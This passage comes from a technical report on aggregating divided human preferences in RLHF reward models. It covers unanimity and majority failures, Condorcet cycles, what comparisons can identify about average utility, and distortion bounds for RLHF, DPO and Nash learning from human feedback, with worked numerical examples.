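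In that construction the reversed gap is tiny too, so policy training would barely change the relative odds of the two responses. Larger errors, like the one for the corrected answer, occur only when the unanimous comparisons are rare or missing. The theorem also shows only that such a reversal can happen, and neither Ge and colleagues nor Hollender and Kraiczy measure how often a trained reward model reverses a unanimous preference.

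Large groups of annotators rarely agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, like those that guide the comparisons in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Violating unanimity would then mean giving a higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

### Richer reward models and better-balanced data

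Hollender and Kraiczy prove that making the reward model more flexible, by replacing the linear reward with a polynomial of any fixed degree, isn't enough to guarantee either standard. Unanimity can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width, given suitable limits on the size of their parameters. Both results assume that the features are frozen and that each annotator's preferences are linear. They conjecture that the failure extends to fixed-size transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

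However, the number of responses in these constructions grows with the flexibility of the model. A polynomial of degree $g$ fails on a set of $g(g+1)+2$ responses, which is 112 for degree 10. For any given set of responses, a flexible enough model can give each one its own score, which restores unanimity. A larger model therefore helps on the responses in its training data, but no fixed size guarantees unanimity on every dataset.

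Hollender and Kraiczy fix this by changing the data. Each comparison has a direction, given by the difference between the two responses' features. In the example, the three disputed directions all lie within 45 degrees of one another. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward respects unanimity for every possible pair, including pairs nobody has compared, if the comparisons cover all directions evenly, all the differences have the same length, and at least two annotators have different weights.

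The proof works by rotating $\theta$. With such balanced data, and for a fixed size of $\theta$, an annotator's loss depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and that annotator's weights, and a smaller angle means a lower loss. If a change that everyone likes lowered the fitted reward, rotating $\theta$ towards that change would reduce its angle to every annotator's weights. Everyone's loss would fall, so the original $\theta$ could not have been the best fit.

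A developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Covering the directions evenly is much harder, since it may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones, and with thousands of features no realistic dataset comes close to covering every direction. Both conditions matter, because Hollender and Kraiczy also construct a case in which the directions are evenly spread but the lengths are unequal, and unanimity fails.

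Majority consistency can fail even with perfectly balanced data, but it may not be desirable in that case. With two groups of annotators, it would require the weights to jump from one group's to the other's as soon as the second group became the majority. A gradual compromise may be better.

### Repairs that change the rule

Ge and colleagues instead use a loss that penalises disagreement with the majority on each pair, rather than with each annotator. The fitted reward then satisfies majority consistency. When some reward agrees with every majority, scaling up its weights pushes the loss towards its lowest possible value, which a reward that gets any pair wrong can't approach.

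But this change doesn't restore unanimity. Ge and colleagues prove that no rule for linear rewards can guarantee unanimity if it uses only the direction of each majority. Sometimes no linear reward agrees with every majority, so the rule must override at least one. Because the rule doesn't use the size of each majority, it may override a unanimous one.

The proposed solution is a rule that also takes account of which preferences are unanimous. It fills a ranking from the top down. A response is eligible for a position if some linear reward could place it there while keeping the positions already filled and respecting every unanimous preference. Of the eligible responses, the rule picks the one that beats the most others by majority vote. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can quickly check whether a response is eligible. The rule satisfies both unanimity and majority consistency.

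The rule would be hard to use in ordinary RLHF because a developer would need to know or estimate the majority's choice and any unanimous preference for every pair. It also produces only a ranking, while policy training depends on the gaps between rewards. Many different weights produce the same ranking but can imply very different gaps.

### When majorities go in a circle

Majority consistency requires nothing if no ranking agrees with every majority, which can happen with only three people. Ana ranks X over Y over Z, Ben ranks Y over Z over X, and Chloe ranks Z over X over Y. Ana and Chloe prefer X to Y, Ana and Ben prefer Y to Z, and Ben and Chloe prefer Z to X. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majorities form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described it.

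Any ranking of X, Y and Z overrides two of the three people on at least one pair. The pooled reward gives all three responses the same score, because each wins half its comparisons. A single reward can't represent the cycle, but a policy can respond to it by choosing among the responses at random.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, leaving ties aside, a reward that agrees with every majority exists exactly when there is no cycle. They also prove that cycles become nearly certain as the number of responses grows, even with only three annotators. Their bound on the probability of at least one cycle among $n$ responses is

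$$\Pr(\text{cycle}) \geq 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants.

To see why, suppose three annotators rank the responses at random. They can rank any three responses in $6^3 = 216$ ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, a chance of 1 in 18. If the $n$ responses are divided into separate groups of three, the rankings within different groups are independent, so the chance that no group contains a cycle is $(17/18)^{n/3}$. With 300 responses this is about 0.3%. The chance that there is no cycle at all is even lower, because cycles can also include responses from different groups.

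Real annotators don't rank at random, and Liu and colleagues extend the result to annotators who tend to favour some responses. But they assume that each annotator draws a ranking independently and that the responses' advantages over one another stay within fixed limits. Annotators with strong shared preferences may produce far fewer cycles. Even when a cycle is guaranteed somewhere among hundreds of responses, it may not include the best ones.

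For cycles to emerge, the number of responses has to grow. Adding annotators can instead remove cycles. If some responses really are more popular than others in this model, then with a fixed set of responses and enough annotators, the majority preferences follow the order of popularity and contain no cycles.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) connects cycles to the features a reward model uses. If the features can't distinguish X from Z, the model must give them equal rewards and predict a 50–50 split, although two-thirds of people prefer Z. With features that distinguish all three responses, the model could give each its own score, but the cycle still prevents it from fitting all three majorities. Dong and colleagues split the model's excess loss into a part due to missing distinctions and a part due to preferences that no single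 reward can fit. They prove that more detailed features reduce the first part but raise a lower bound on the second.

They conclude that features with an intermediate level of detail may be best. In experiments on simulated preferences and on people's ratings of jokes and sushi, such features often gave the lowest total loss. The theory supports this conclusion less than it may seem to. If more detailed features keep all the old distinctions, a reward model need not use the new ones, so its best achievable loss on the same comparisons can't rise. In the example with X, Y and Z, the best fit predicts 50–50 for every pair with either set of features, and only the label on the loss changes. The higher losses with more detailed features therefore probably come from how the rewards were fitted.

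### One label per comparison

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, reach a more favourable conclusion about ordinary RLHF. They point out that usually only one person labels each comparison, so the recorded share preferring a given response in a pair is 0 or 1, as it is after a majority vote. An unrestricted reward therefore again follows Copeland's rule. If the labels are consistent with some order, the reward reproduces that order, and a response that beats all the others comes first. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice.

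This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, whose theorem concerns how often cycles occur, whereas majority consistency applies only when there is no cycle. But in Xiao and colleagues' result, the "majority" on each pair is the one person who labelled it. If a different randomly chosen person labels each pair in the short-story example, where A beats both rivals by 60 to 40 and B always beats C, the possible results are:

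| Recorded winners | Probability | Order of fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, A over C, B over C | 36% | A, B, C |
| B over A, A over C, B over C | 24% | B, A, C |
| B over A, C over A, B over C | 16% | B, C, A |
| A over B, C over A, B over C | 24% | all equal |

The fitted reward agrees with the recorded labels whenever they are consistent, but it matches the population's majorities in only 36% of cases. In another 24%, the labels form a cycle even though the population's majorities don't.

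A reward model that generalises also combines labels from many similar prompts. If a thousand prompts ask for comments on a short story, and one person labels each pair of responses to each prompt, about 600 of the thousand labels comparing frank with softened criticism will favour frank criticism. A model that treats these prompts alike again fits a 60–40 split and can again rank softened criticism first.

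## What comparisons cannot reveal about a divided population

In the short-story example, the comparisons couldn't show which response was better on average, but the people in it never made mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people make mistakes, and they make fewer when their preference is stronger. A developer could therefore work out how strong one person's preference was if that person chose between the same two responses many times, but not if many anonymous people each chose once.

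### Two populations with the same win rate

Suppose people choose between a detailed answer and a brief one. In an indifferent population, everyone gets the same utility from both, so each wins 50% of the time. In a divided population, a third of people prefer the detailed answer by 4 units of utility, and two-thirds prefer the brief one by 1.05. The keen third choose the detailed answer 98.2% of the time and the others choose it 25.9% of the time, so it wins

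$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.982) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.259) \approx 0.50.$$

The win rate is the same, but in the divided population the detailed answer has the higher average utility, by $(4 - 2 \times 1.05)/3 \approx 0.63$. If the preferences are reversed, so that a third prefer the brief answer by 4 and the rest prefer the detailed one by 1.05, the win rate is still 50%, but the brief answer has the higher average utility by about 0.63. Recruiting more annotators would make the estimate of the win rate more precise, but it would not show which answer has the higher average utility.

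This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. A preference of 4 units moves a person's choices 48 percentage points from 50%, and a preference of 1.05 units moves them 24 points. The stronger preference is nearly four times as large but has only twice the effect, so twice as many people with the mild opposing preference can cancel it out. Halpern and colleagues note that the same problem arises for any curve that isn't a straight line.

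Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when people choose without error, any deterministic method will rank average utilities wrongly for some population, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. Procaccia and colleagues extended the result to the Bradley–Terry model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extended it to any continuous relation between utility and choice. These results show that mistakes are possible, but not how much they can reduce utility.

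### What a second answer adds

If everyone answers the same question twice, and each person's two answers are independent, the two answers agree 50% of the time in the indifferent population. In the divided population, they agree 96% of the time for the keen third and 62% for the others, or 73% overall. Pairs of answers from the same person therefore reveal that the population is divided.

Two comparisons from each person don't reveal which answer is better on average, because 73% of people in the mirror-image population would also make the same choice both times. A third comparison would help, because 33% of people in the divided population would choose the detailed answer all three times and 27% the brief one, and these figures swap in the mirror image.

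People remember their earlier answers, so their answers to a repeated question are rarely independent. Asking related questions instead avoids this, but the developer must then assume something about how preferences carry over from one question to another. The usual assumption is the linear model from the previous section, in which everyone judges responses by the same features but each person weights those features in their own way.

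### How far one answer per person can go

With that model, *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. This is compatible with the results above because it rests on stronger assumptions, namely that people answer without error, that the developer can ask about differences in every direction of the feature space, and that everyone's vector of weights has the same magnitude.

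Take one person with weights $\theta$ on frankness and length. A question offers a change in some direction $q$, such as "franker and a little shorter", and the person accepts it if $\theta \cdot q \geq 0$. They accept half of all directions, and these are centred on $\theta$. Averaging over all directions, with a rejected one counted as zero, therefore gives an arrow that points along $\theta$:

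$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathbf{1}\{\theta \cdot q \geq 0\}\, q\big] = c\,\theta,$$

where $c$ depends only on the number of features and is $1/\pi$ for two. Since this is an average, each question can go to a different person. The result is then $c$ times the population's average weights, which give the average utility of any response.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal length. A person's trade-offs show how much they care about frankness compared with length, but not how much more or less they care about either than other people do. Ge and colleagues give everyone the same total, so a person who cares four times as much about everything counts no more than anyone else. That may be fair, but it is the developer's choice, and the data can't confirm it.

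If utilities are linear, the Bradley–Terry model also lets us infer average utility from win rates between very similar responses, because the logistic curve is almost straight near zero. An answer one-tenth of the way from brief to detailed would beat the brief one 51.5% of the time in the divided population and 48.5% in its mirror image. But telling 51.5% from 50% takes roughly 4,000 comparisons, and someone has to write an answer that differs by just that much.

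Even when single answers reveal the average utility, they don't show how utility is spread across people. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian rule ranks the first response higher. One such rule, Nash welfare, multiplies people's utilities, and $2 \times 2$ is more than $3 \times 1$.

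Single comparisons can't support such a rule. Ge and colleagues show this with a population in which half the people have weights $\theta$ and half have $-\theta$. Every question splits these people 50–50, whatever $\theta$ is. A population split over frankness therefore looks the same as one split over length, although a very frank answer would divide only the first.

Two answers per person separate these populations. A developer can ask each person to compare a standard answer with one that is much franker and slightly longer, and then with one that is much franker and slightly shorter. If people are split over frankness, each person accepts both changes or rejects both, whereas if they are split over length, each accepts one and rejects the other. Ge and colleagues prove that, in their model, two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of weights, so a developer can evaluate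 any welfare function. One graded answer per person, stating whether they *strongly* prefer a response, is also enough if everyone uses the same threshold for "strongly", and almost any threshold works.

### Choices among three responses

When someone picks the best of three responses, that choice gives two linked comparisons, because the same person has preferred the winner to each of the others. Suppose each step from brief to medium to detailed adds 3 units of utility for half the population and subtracts 3 for the other half. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But when people choose among all three, the medium answer wins only 5% of the time, compared with 33% in an indifferent population.

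*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) applies a theorem from economics to this problem. With linear utilities and Bradley–Terry-style noise, one two-way choice per person doesn't identify the distribution of weights, but one choice among three or more options does. Many two-way choices per person would also work, but each person would have to judge at least as many varied pairs as there are features, which can mean thousands.

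They tested the idea on three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated user made one choice, and an algorithm sorted the users into types while training a model for each type. When users chose among three options instead of two, accuracy rose from 52% and 55% to 58% on both opposed personalities, but fell from 65% to 63% on the third. Models trained with each user's true type given reached 71% to 77%. The third option helped where the theory predicts, but one choice per person was still far from enough in practice.

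*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) drops the features and assumes instead that utilities across the population follow a joint bell curve. Each response has a mean utility, and each pair of responses has a covariance, which shows whether people who like one tend to like the other. Infinitely many combinations of means and covariances always fit pairwise choices equally well, but best-of-three choices narrow them to one. This is also why distributional preference learning, which uses pairwise data, has to assume that a person's utilities for different responses are independent.

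The covariances matter when a developer wants to offer several responses. On a dataset of sushi preferences, a model without covariances recommended a two-item menu of tuna and fatty tuna. The model trained on best-of-three choices replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which people who dislike tuna tend to prefer.

The gains in predicting choices were smaller. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested how well each model predicted a person's choice between two items from that person's ranking of four others, using data on sushi, jokes and films. The correlated model did 1 to 5 points better when trained on best-of-three choices than on pairs. But it rarely beat a simple model that ignores correlations, and by at most about 2 points, on sushi. The number of choices the method needs also grows with the square of the number of responses, which is manageable for a menu but not for open-ended text,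 unless features link the responses.

### Response times

People usually decide faster when they prefer one option more strongly. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to recover average utility from one anonymous choice per person and the time it took. It uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold in favour of one. The evidence drifts towards the option the person prefers, at a speed equal to the difference in utility. Without the response times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

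In the divided population, most people who choose the detailed answer belong to the keen third. Under this model, choices of the detailed answer would take about 31% less time on average than choices of the brief one. The two would take equally long in the indifferent population, and the brief answer would be the faster choice in the mirror image. Echenique and colleagues derive a formula that gives quick choices a large weight and slow ones a weight near zero, so that the weighted votes average to the mean difference in utility.

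On simulated data and on real choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones, the method did about as well as a version that knew the true threshold. A method that used only the choices stopped improving even when given more data. Comparing two long pieces of text is a harder case, because reading may take much longer than deciding. The model can allow for time that isn't spent deciding, but reading speed varies between people and between responses.

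### What each method assumes

| Feedback from each person | What it identifies | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison | Average weights | Linear utilities, weights of equal length, no errors, questions in every direction |
| Two comparisons | All weights in the population | The same, but the result extends to Bradley–Terry noise |
| One graded answer | All weights in the population | As for one comparison, plus a shared meaning of "strongly" and control over how far responses differ |
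| One choice among three or more | All weights in the population | Linear utilities, equally noisy choices, few extreme weights, features that vary freely around zero, preferences unrelated to which responses people see |
| One best-of-three choice | Means and covariances, up to a common scale | Utilities that follow a joint bell curve, measured relative to each person's own average |
| One comparison and its response time | Average utility | The drift-diffusion model, a shared threshold, limits on the strength of preferences; linear utilities if there are many responses |

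Every method needs an assumption that puts different people's utilities on one scale. Careless clicking looks the same as weak preferences unless everyone's choices are equally noisy. Likewise, a cautious person who makes every decision slowly looks indifferent if the model uses the same decision threshold for everyone.

### Why the average is hard to reach directly

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy for everyone should maximise the average reward across types of user, because comparisons determine each type's reward only up to an added constant. Suppose experts get 3 from the detailed answer and 1 from the brief one, while beginners get 0 and 1.5. Maximising the lowest reward selects the brief answer. Adding 5 to both of the beginners' rewards fits the same comparisons equally well, but the rule then selects the detailed answer. The average favours the detailed answer in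 both cases. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the rewards avoid this problem, and equal weights are the natural choice.

This result is only a limited case against egalitarian rules, because the proof covers only rules that score a response from the types' rewards for that response alone. Chidambaram and colleagues instead measure how much each type loses compared with its own best policy. The constants cancel in that difference, so a developer can minimise the largest loss without knowing them.

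A developer needs some information about who gave which answer to find the average. If the data link two answers from each person, a developer can estimate how much preferences vary and use this to correct the DPO loss. The correction is approximate and cannot distinguish the divided population from its mirror image.

With much richer data, an exact method exists. Suppose one person of each type labels every pair, and let $\Delta_u$ be the difference in reward for type $u$. Since $\sigma(\Delta)/\sigma(-\Delta) = e^{\Delta}$,

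$$\frac{\Pr(\text{all choose the detailed answer})}{\Pr(\text{all choose the brief answer})} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}.$$

Unanimous labels therefore reveal the sum of the rewards. If one person comes from the keen third of the divided population and two come from the rest, all three choose the detailed answer 6.6% of the time and the brief one 1.0% of the time. The ratio is about 6.7, or $e^{1.9}$, and dividing 1.9 by three gives the correct average of 0.63. But the method discards the other 92% of cases, and unanimity is even rarer when there are more types.

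Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for methods like DPO, which train directly on the comparisons. When there are more than three types and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, any consistent direct loss, meaning one that converges to the best policy, must ignore every pair on which the types disagree, so it cannot use data efficiently.

In a test with three simulated annotator types who preferred long, short and medium-length text, training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, the experimenters redrew the three types' labels for each pair until they agreed, and the comparison doesn't count the discarded labels. The ordinary reward model also reached 89.6% agreement, so pooling can come close to the average even without a guarantee.

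The alternative is to learn a separate reward for each type, average them, and use the average to relabel the comparisons before running DPO. This uses all the data and converges to the right policy if the separate rewards can be learned.

### What to record

The most useful addition to a dataset is a pseudonymous identifier that links each person's answers. If annotators choose among three or more responses, the dataset should record all the responses they saw and the one they chose. Splitting a best-of-four choice into three anonymous pairs discards the record that one person made all three comparisons, which is what makes the choice informative.

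Annotators should also be able to say that they have no preference, or a strong one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that a forced choice can make indifference look like disagreement. Response times take little effort to log, though standard preference datasets omit them. They are easier to interpret alongside the length of each response. Repeating a few questions, spaced well apart, would help measure how noisy each person's choices are.

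The theorem about choices among three responses also assumes that people's preferences are unrelated to the prompts and responses they are shown. PRISM does not meet this condition, because participants' own prompts and scores determined what they saw. Assigning some prompts and responses at random, and recording which ones, would give researchers a subset of the data that meets the condition.

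## How much average satisfaction a single reward can lose

Since anonymous comparisons can't always show which of two answers has the higher average utility, a method that relies on them will sometimes pick the worse one. The size of the loss depends on how much the average utilities of two tied answers can differ.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, express this loss as a ratio called distortion. They take the average utility of the best possible policy, which a developer could find if they knew everyone's utilities, and divide it by the average utility of the policy that a method produces from unlimited comparisons. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all populations. A method with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best possible average utility.

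The ratio requires a common scale with a zero point, so Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1. They model each person's choices with a Bradley–Terry model, in which person $i$ picks $y$ over $z$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u_i(y)-u_i(z)))$. The utilities $u_i$ vary between people, but the choice sharpness $\eta$ is the same for everyone. A person picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 73% of the time at $\eta = 1$ and about 99% of the time at $\eta = 5$. The analysis covers one prompt at a time and assumes the reward model can score each response independently, so it leaves out failures caused by shared parameters.

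The divided population from the previous section fits this scale with $\eta = 4$. The keen third get utility 1 from the detailed answer and 0 from the brief one, while the rest get 0 from the detailed answer and 0.26 from the brief one. The answers tie, but the detailed one has about 1.9 times the average utility.

### Two straight lines around the logistic curve

Win rates hide average utilities because the logistic curve bends, but the curve stays between two straight lines. For a difference $d$ between 0 and 1,

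$$s\,d \;\le\; \sigma(\eta d) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,d, \qquad \text{with } s = \sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12.$$

The upper line touches the curve at $d = 0$, where the curve is steepest. The lower line joins the curve's points at $d = 0$ and $d = 1$. From these lines, Gölz and colleagues derive a limit on the win rate between any two responses:

$$P(y \succ z) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,\bar u(y) - s\,\bar u(z),$$

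where $\bar u$ is average utility. To see why, take one person. If they prefer $y$, the upper line gives at most $\tfrac{\eta}{4}(u(y)-u(z))$, and putting the smaller slope $s$ in front of $u(z)$ can only raise that. If they prefer $z$, the lower line gives at most $s(u(y)-u(z))$, and putting the larger slope in front of $u(y)$ can only raise it. Averaging over people gives the inequality.

Now suppose $y$ wins at least half its comparisons with $z$. The left side is then zero or more, so

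$$\frac{\bar u(z)}{\bar u(y)} \;\le\; \frac{\eta/4}{s} \;=\; \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}} \;=:\; D(\eta).$$

A response that ties with or beats another therefore has at least $1/D(\eta)$ of the other's average utility. At $\eta = 4$, $D(\eta)$ is 2.07, so the ratio of 1.9 in the divided population is close to the worst possible.

### The loss that no method can rule out

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below $D(\eta)$ if each person makes only one comparison. In one example, $\eta = 5$ and a prompt has many responses, one of them special. About 20% of people get a utility of 1 from the special response and 0 from all the others. The remaining 80% get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. The special response wins 99% of its comparisons in the small group and 38% in the large one, so it wins 50% overall. The other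 responses tie because everyone is indifferent between them.

Each response then has an even chance of winning any comparison, whichever response is special, so a method can only guess which one it is. With many responses, it will nearly always guess wrong. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, a ratio of about 2.5. Replacing 0.1 with smaller numbers, and adjusting the group sizes to keep the comparisons even, brings the ratio arbitrarily close to $D(5) = 2.53$.

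If each person makes several comparisons, a method could use how that person's comparisons are related to find the special response. But the bound still applies to any method, such as RLHF, that rarely picks a response that loses a majority vote against every other response.

| Choice sharpness $\eta$ | Favourite beats least favourite | Best possible distortion, $D(\eta)$ | Guaranteed average if the best is 0.6 | Distortion of RLHF without a KL limit |
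|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 0.55 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 0.46 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.53 | 0.24 | 3.48 to 6.42 |

A method that achieves the best possible distortion keeps at least 92% of the best average utility at $\eta = 1$, 76% at $\eta = 2$ and 39% at $\eta = 5$. For large $\eta$, $D(\eta)$ is roughly $\eta/2$. Gölz and colleagues suggest $\eta \approx 4.6$ as an illustration. At that value, people pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, and the best possible distortion is 2.34. The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because they make fewer of the mistakes that reveal how strong a preference is.

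### What RLHF loses without a KL limit

Without a penalty or limit on distance from the reference model, RLHF puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion in this case is at most $D(\eta)^2$, which is of order $\eta^2$, and at least about $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large. The last column of the table gives the range between these bounds.

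The square appears because RLHF compares two responses by how each does against other responses. The response with the highest Borda score wins at least half its comparisons with randomly drawn responses, so its average utility is at least $1/D(\eta)$ of theirs. It also does at least as well against those responses as the best response does, but this comparison with the best response is indirect, so the curve's bend affects it a second time.

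An example adapted from their proof shows how the indirect contest goes wrong at $\eta = 5$:

| Share of people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 16% | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 64% | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Average utility | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Suppose the model that generates the candidates writes B 90% of the time, and A and C 5% each. Most comparisons are against B, which loses to C 51.8% of the time and to A 50.3% of the time. C therefore gets the highest Borda score, and RLHF always gives C. Yet A beats C in 58% of their direct comparisons and has 2.9 times C's average utility. That ratio exceeds $D(5)$, the limit for a response that at least ties with A.

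### How a KL limit can make the loss much larger

In their analysis with a KL limit, Gölz and colleagues cap how far the policy may move from the reference model and compare that policy with the best one under the same cap. They also show that the usual KL penalty amounts to such a limit.

The limit can force RLHF to choose between responses that the reward model scores badly. Suppose students ask a small model for help with maths problems, again with $\eta = 5$. For 97% of them, a full solution is worth 1, a hint 0.2 and a joke 0. For the other 3%, a joke is worth 1 and the other responses are worth 0. The developer reuses comparisons of a stronger model's responses, of which 99% are full solutions, 0.5% are hints and 0.5% are jokes.

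Hints win 3.2% of their comparisons with full solutions, and jokes win 3.6%. Jokes do slightly better because the few students who want them choose them almost every time. Nearly all the comparisons involve a full solution, so the pooled reward ranks jokes above hints, even though hints win 71% of the few comparisons between the two.

This does harm because the small model almost never writes full solutions, which have the highest reward, and the KL limit prevents it from moving far enough to start writing them. If it begins with hints and jokes in equal proportions, it can only shift probability between them. RLHF shifts it to jokes, for an average utility of about 0.03, while hints would give 0.19, 6.5 times as much.

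The ratio grows quickly with $\eta$. At $\eta = 10$, a similar example with a hint worth 0.1 and only 0.02% of students wanting jokes gives a ratio of about 500, provided that full solutions dominate the data even more heavily. Without a KL limit, the ratio could be at most 25. Gölz and colleagues use such examples to prove that RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with $\eta$. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in their setting, so its distortion also grows exponentially.

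The loss can be worse if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that, for some ways of pairing responses, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any $\eta$. They note that this matters for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to users' choices. Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its pairs are not independent draws.

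### Drawing the comparisons from the starting model

The students' data came from a different model than the one being trained. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss is exponential because of this mismatch. The paper analyses RLHF with reward clipping, which caps very high and very low fitted rewards before policy training. With a KL limit, the size of the rewards matters as well as their order, and clipping bounds their size.

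Their bound depends on $B$, a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its probability under the reference model. For a range of KL strengths they call representative, the worst-case distortion is proportional to $\eta B$, apart from smaller logarithmic factors. They prove upper and lower bounds of this size, so clipping doesn't remove the effect of the mismatch.

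But $B$ grows slowly because it is a logarithm. If full solutions make up 99% of the data and the small model writes one in a million responses, $B$ is about 14. If it writes one in a billion, $B$ is about 21. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss in its summary as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

When the reference model generates the responses that annotators compare, as in the standard pipeline, the distortion is at most a constant times $\eta$. No method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. The guarantee weakens when a developer reuses comparisons of another model's responses, and it doesn't cover RLHF without clipping.

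### Nash learning from human feedback

In 2024, Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which uses no scores and instead trains a policy to win direct comparisons against other policies.

1. The developer trains a preference model that takes two responses and predicts $P(y \succ z)$, the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$.
2. Two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, each write a response to the same prompt. The win rate $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a random person prefers the response from $\pi$.
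3. The method looks for the policy with the best win rate against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Both policies must either stay within the same distance of the reference model or incur a KL penalty for moving away from it. The contest is symmetric, so without a penalty $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against every permitted opponent. When both players use $\pi^*$, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither gains by changing strategy alone.

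For one prompt with a fixed list of responses and no KL limit, the solution is a voting rule called maximal lotteries. If one response beats every other by majority, the rule always picks it. If the majorities form a cycle, the rule picks at random, with probabilities calculated from the votes.

Take the cycle from earlier in this report. Suppose 35% of people share Ana's ranking (X, Y, Z), 40% share Ben's (Y, Z, X) and 25% share Chloe's (Z, X, Y). X then beats Y by 60 to 40, Y beats Z by 75 to 25, and Z beats X by 65 to 35. The margins are 20, 50 and 30 points. Let $p_X$, $p_Y$ and $p_Z$ be the probabilities in the lottery. For the lottery to tie with an opponent who always plays X, its losses from playing Y must balance its gains from playing Z:

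$$20\,p_Y = 30\,p_Z.$$

Similarly, a tie against Y requires $20\,p_X = 50\,p_Z$. The probabilities add up to one, so they are 50% for X, 30% for Y and 20% for Z, each proportional to the margin between the other two responses. The lottery wins $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.65 = 0.5$ of the time against an opponent who always plays X, and the same is true against Y and Z. RLHF would always give Y, which has the highest Borda score, although 60% of people prefer X to Y.

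Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF has a distortion of exactly $D(\eta)$, about $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large, and that no method can guarantee a lower distortion from one comparison per person. The proof uses the straight-line inequality only once. The policy with the highest average utility is one of the permitted opponents, so NLHF wins at least half its comparisons against that policy, and NLHF's average utility is therefore at least $1/D(\eta)$ of the best. The guarantee holds for any reference model, any KL limit and any way of choosing the pairs, as long as the data include every pair. In the maths example, NLHF would move towards hints because they beat jokes in direct comparisons.

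The guarantee has two drawbacks. When there is a cycle, the target is random, so a user who asks the same question twice may get X once and Z the next time. That may be fine for a poem but awkward for medical advice. The probabilities also don't match the sizes of the groups. Ben's group (40%) sees its favourite only 30% of the time, while Ana's group (35%) sees its favourite half the time.

Training is also harder. Linear programming finds the lottery quickly when the list of responses is short, but nobody can list every text a language model could produce. Developers instead use self-play, in which the policy competes against responses from its own earlier versions. Halpern and colleagues add that near-copies of a response can affect a maximal lottery, however close they are, although exact copies don't.

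### Guarantees for people who make no mistakes

If people always choose the response they prefer, $\eta$ is infinite and $D(\eta)$ gives no guarantee. Any guarantee must then come from assumptions about the utilities. Voting theory usually assumes that each person's utilities add up to 1, but even then the distortion of the best randomised rule grows with the square root of the number of responses. A prompt to a language model has practically unlimited responses, so that bound is of little use.

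*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) replaces the number of responses with the number of features, $d$. It uses the linear model of utility again, but with non-negative weights and features. Each person's weights add up to 1, as do each response's features. The paper assumes that people report full and accurate rankings, and that the responses are varied enough for each person's weights to match some mixture of them.

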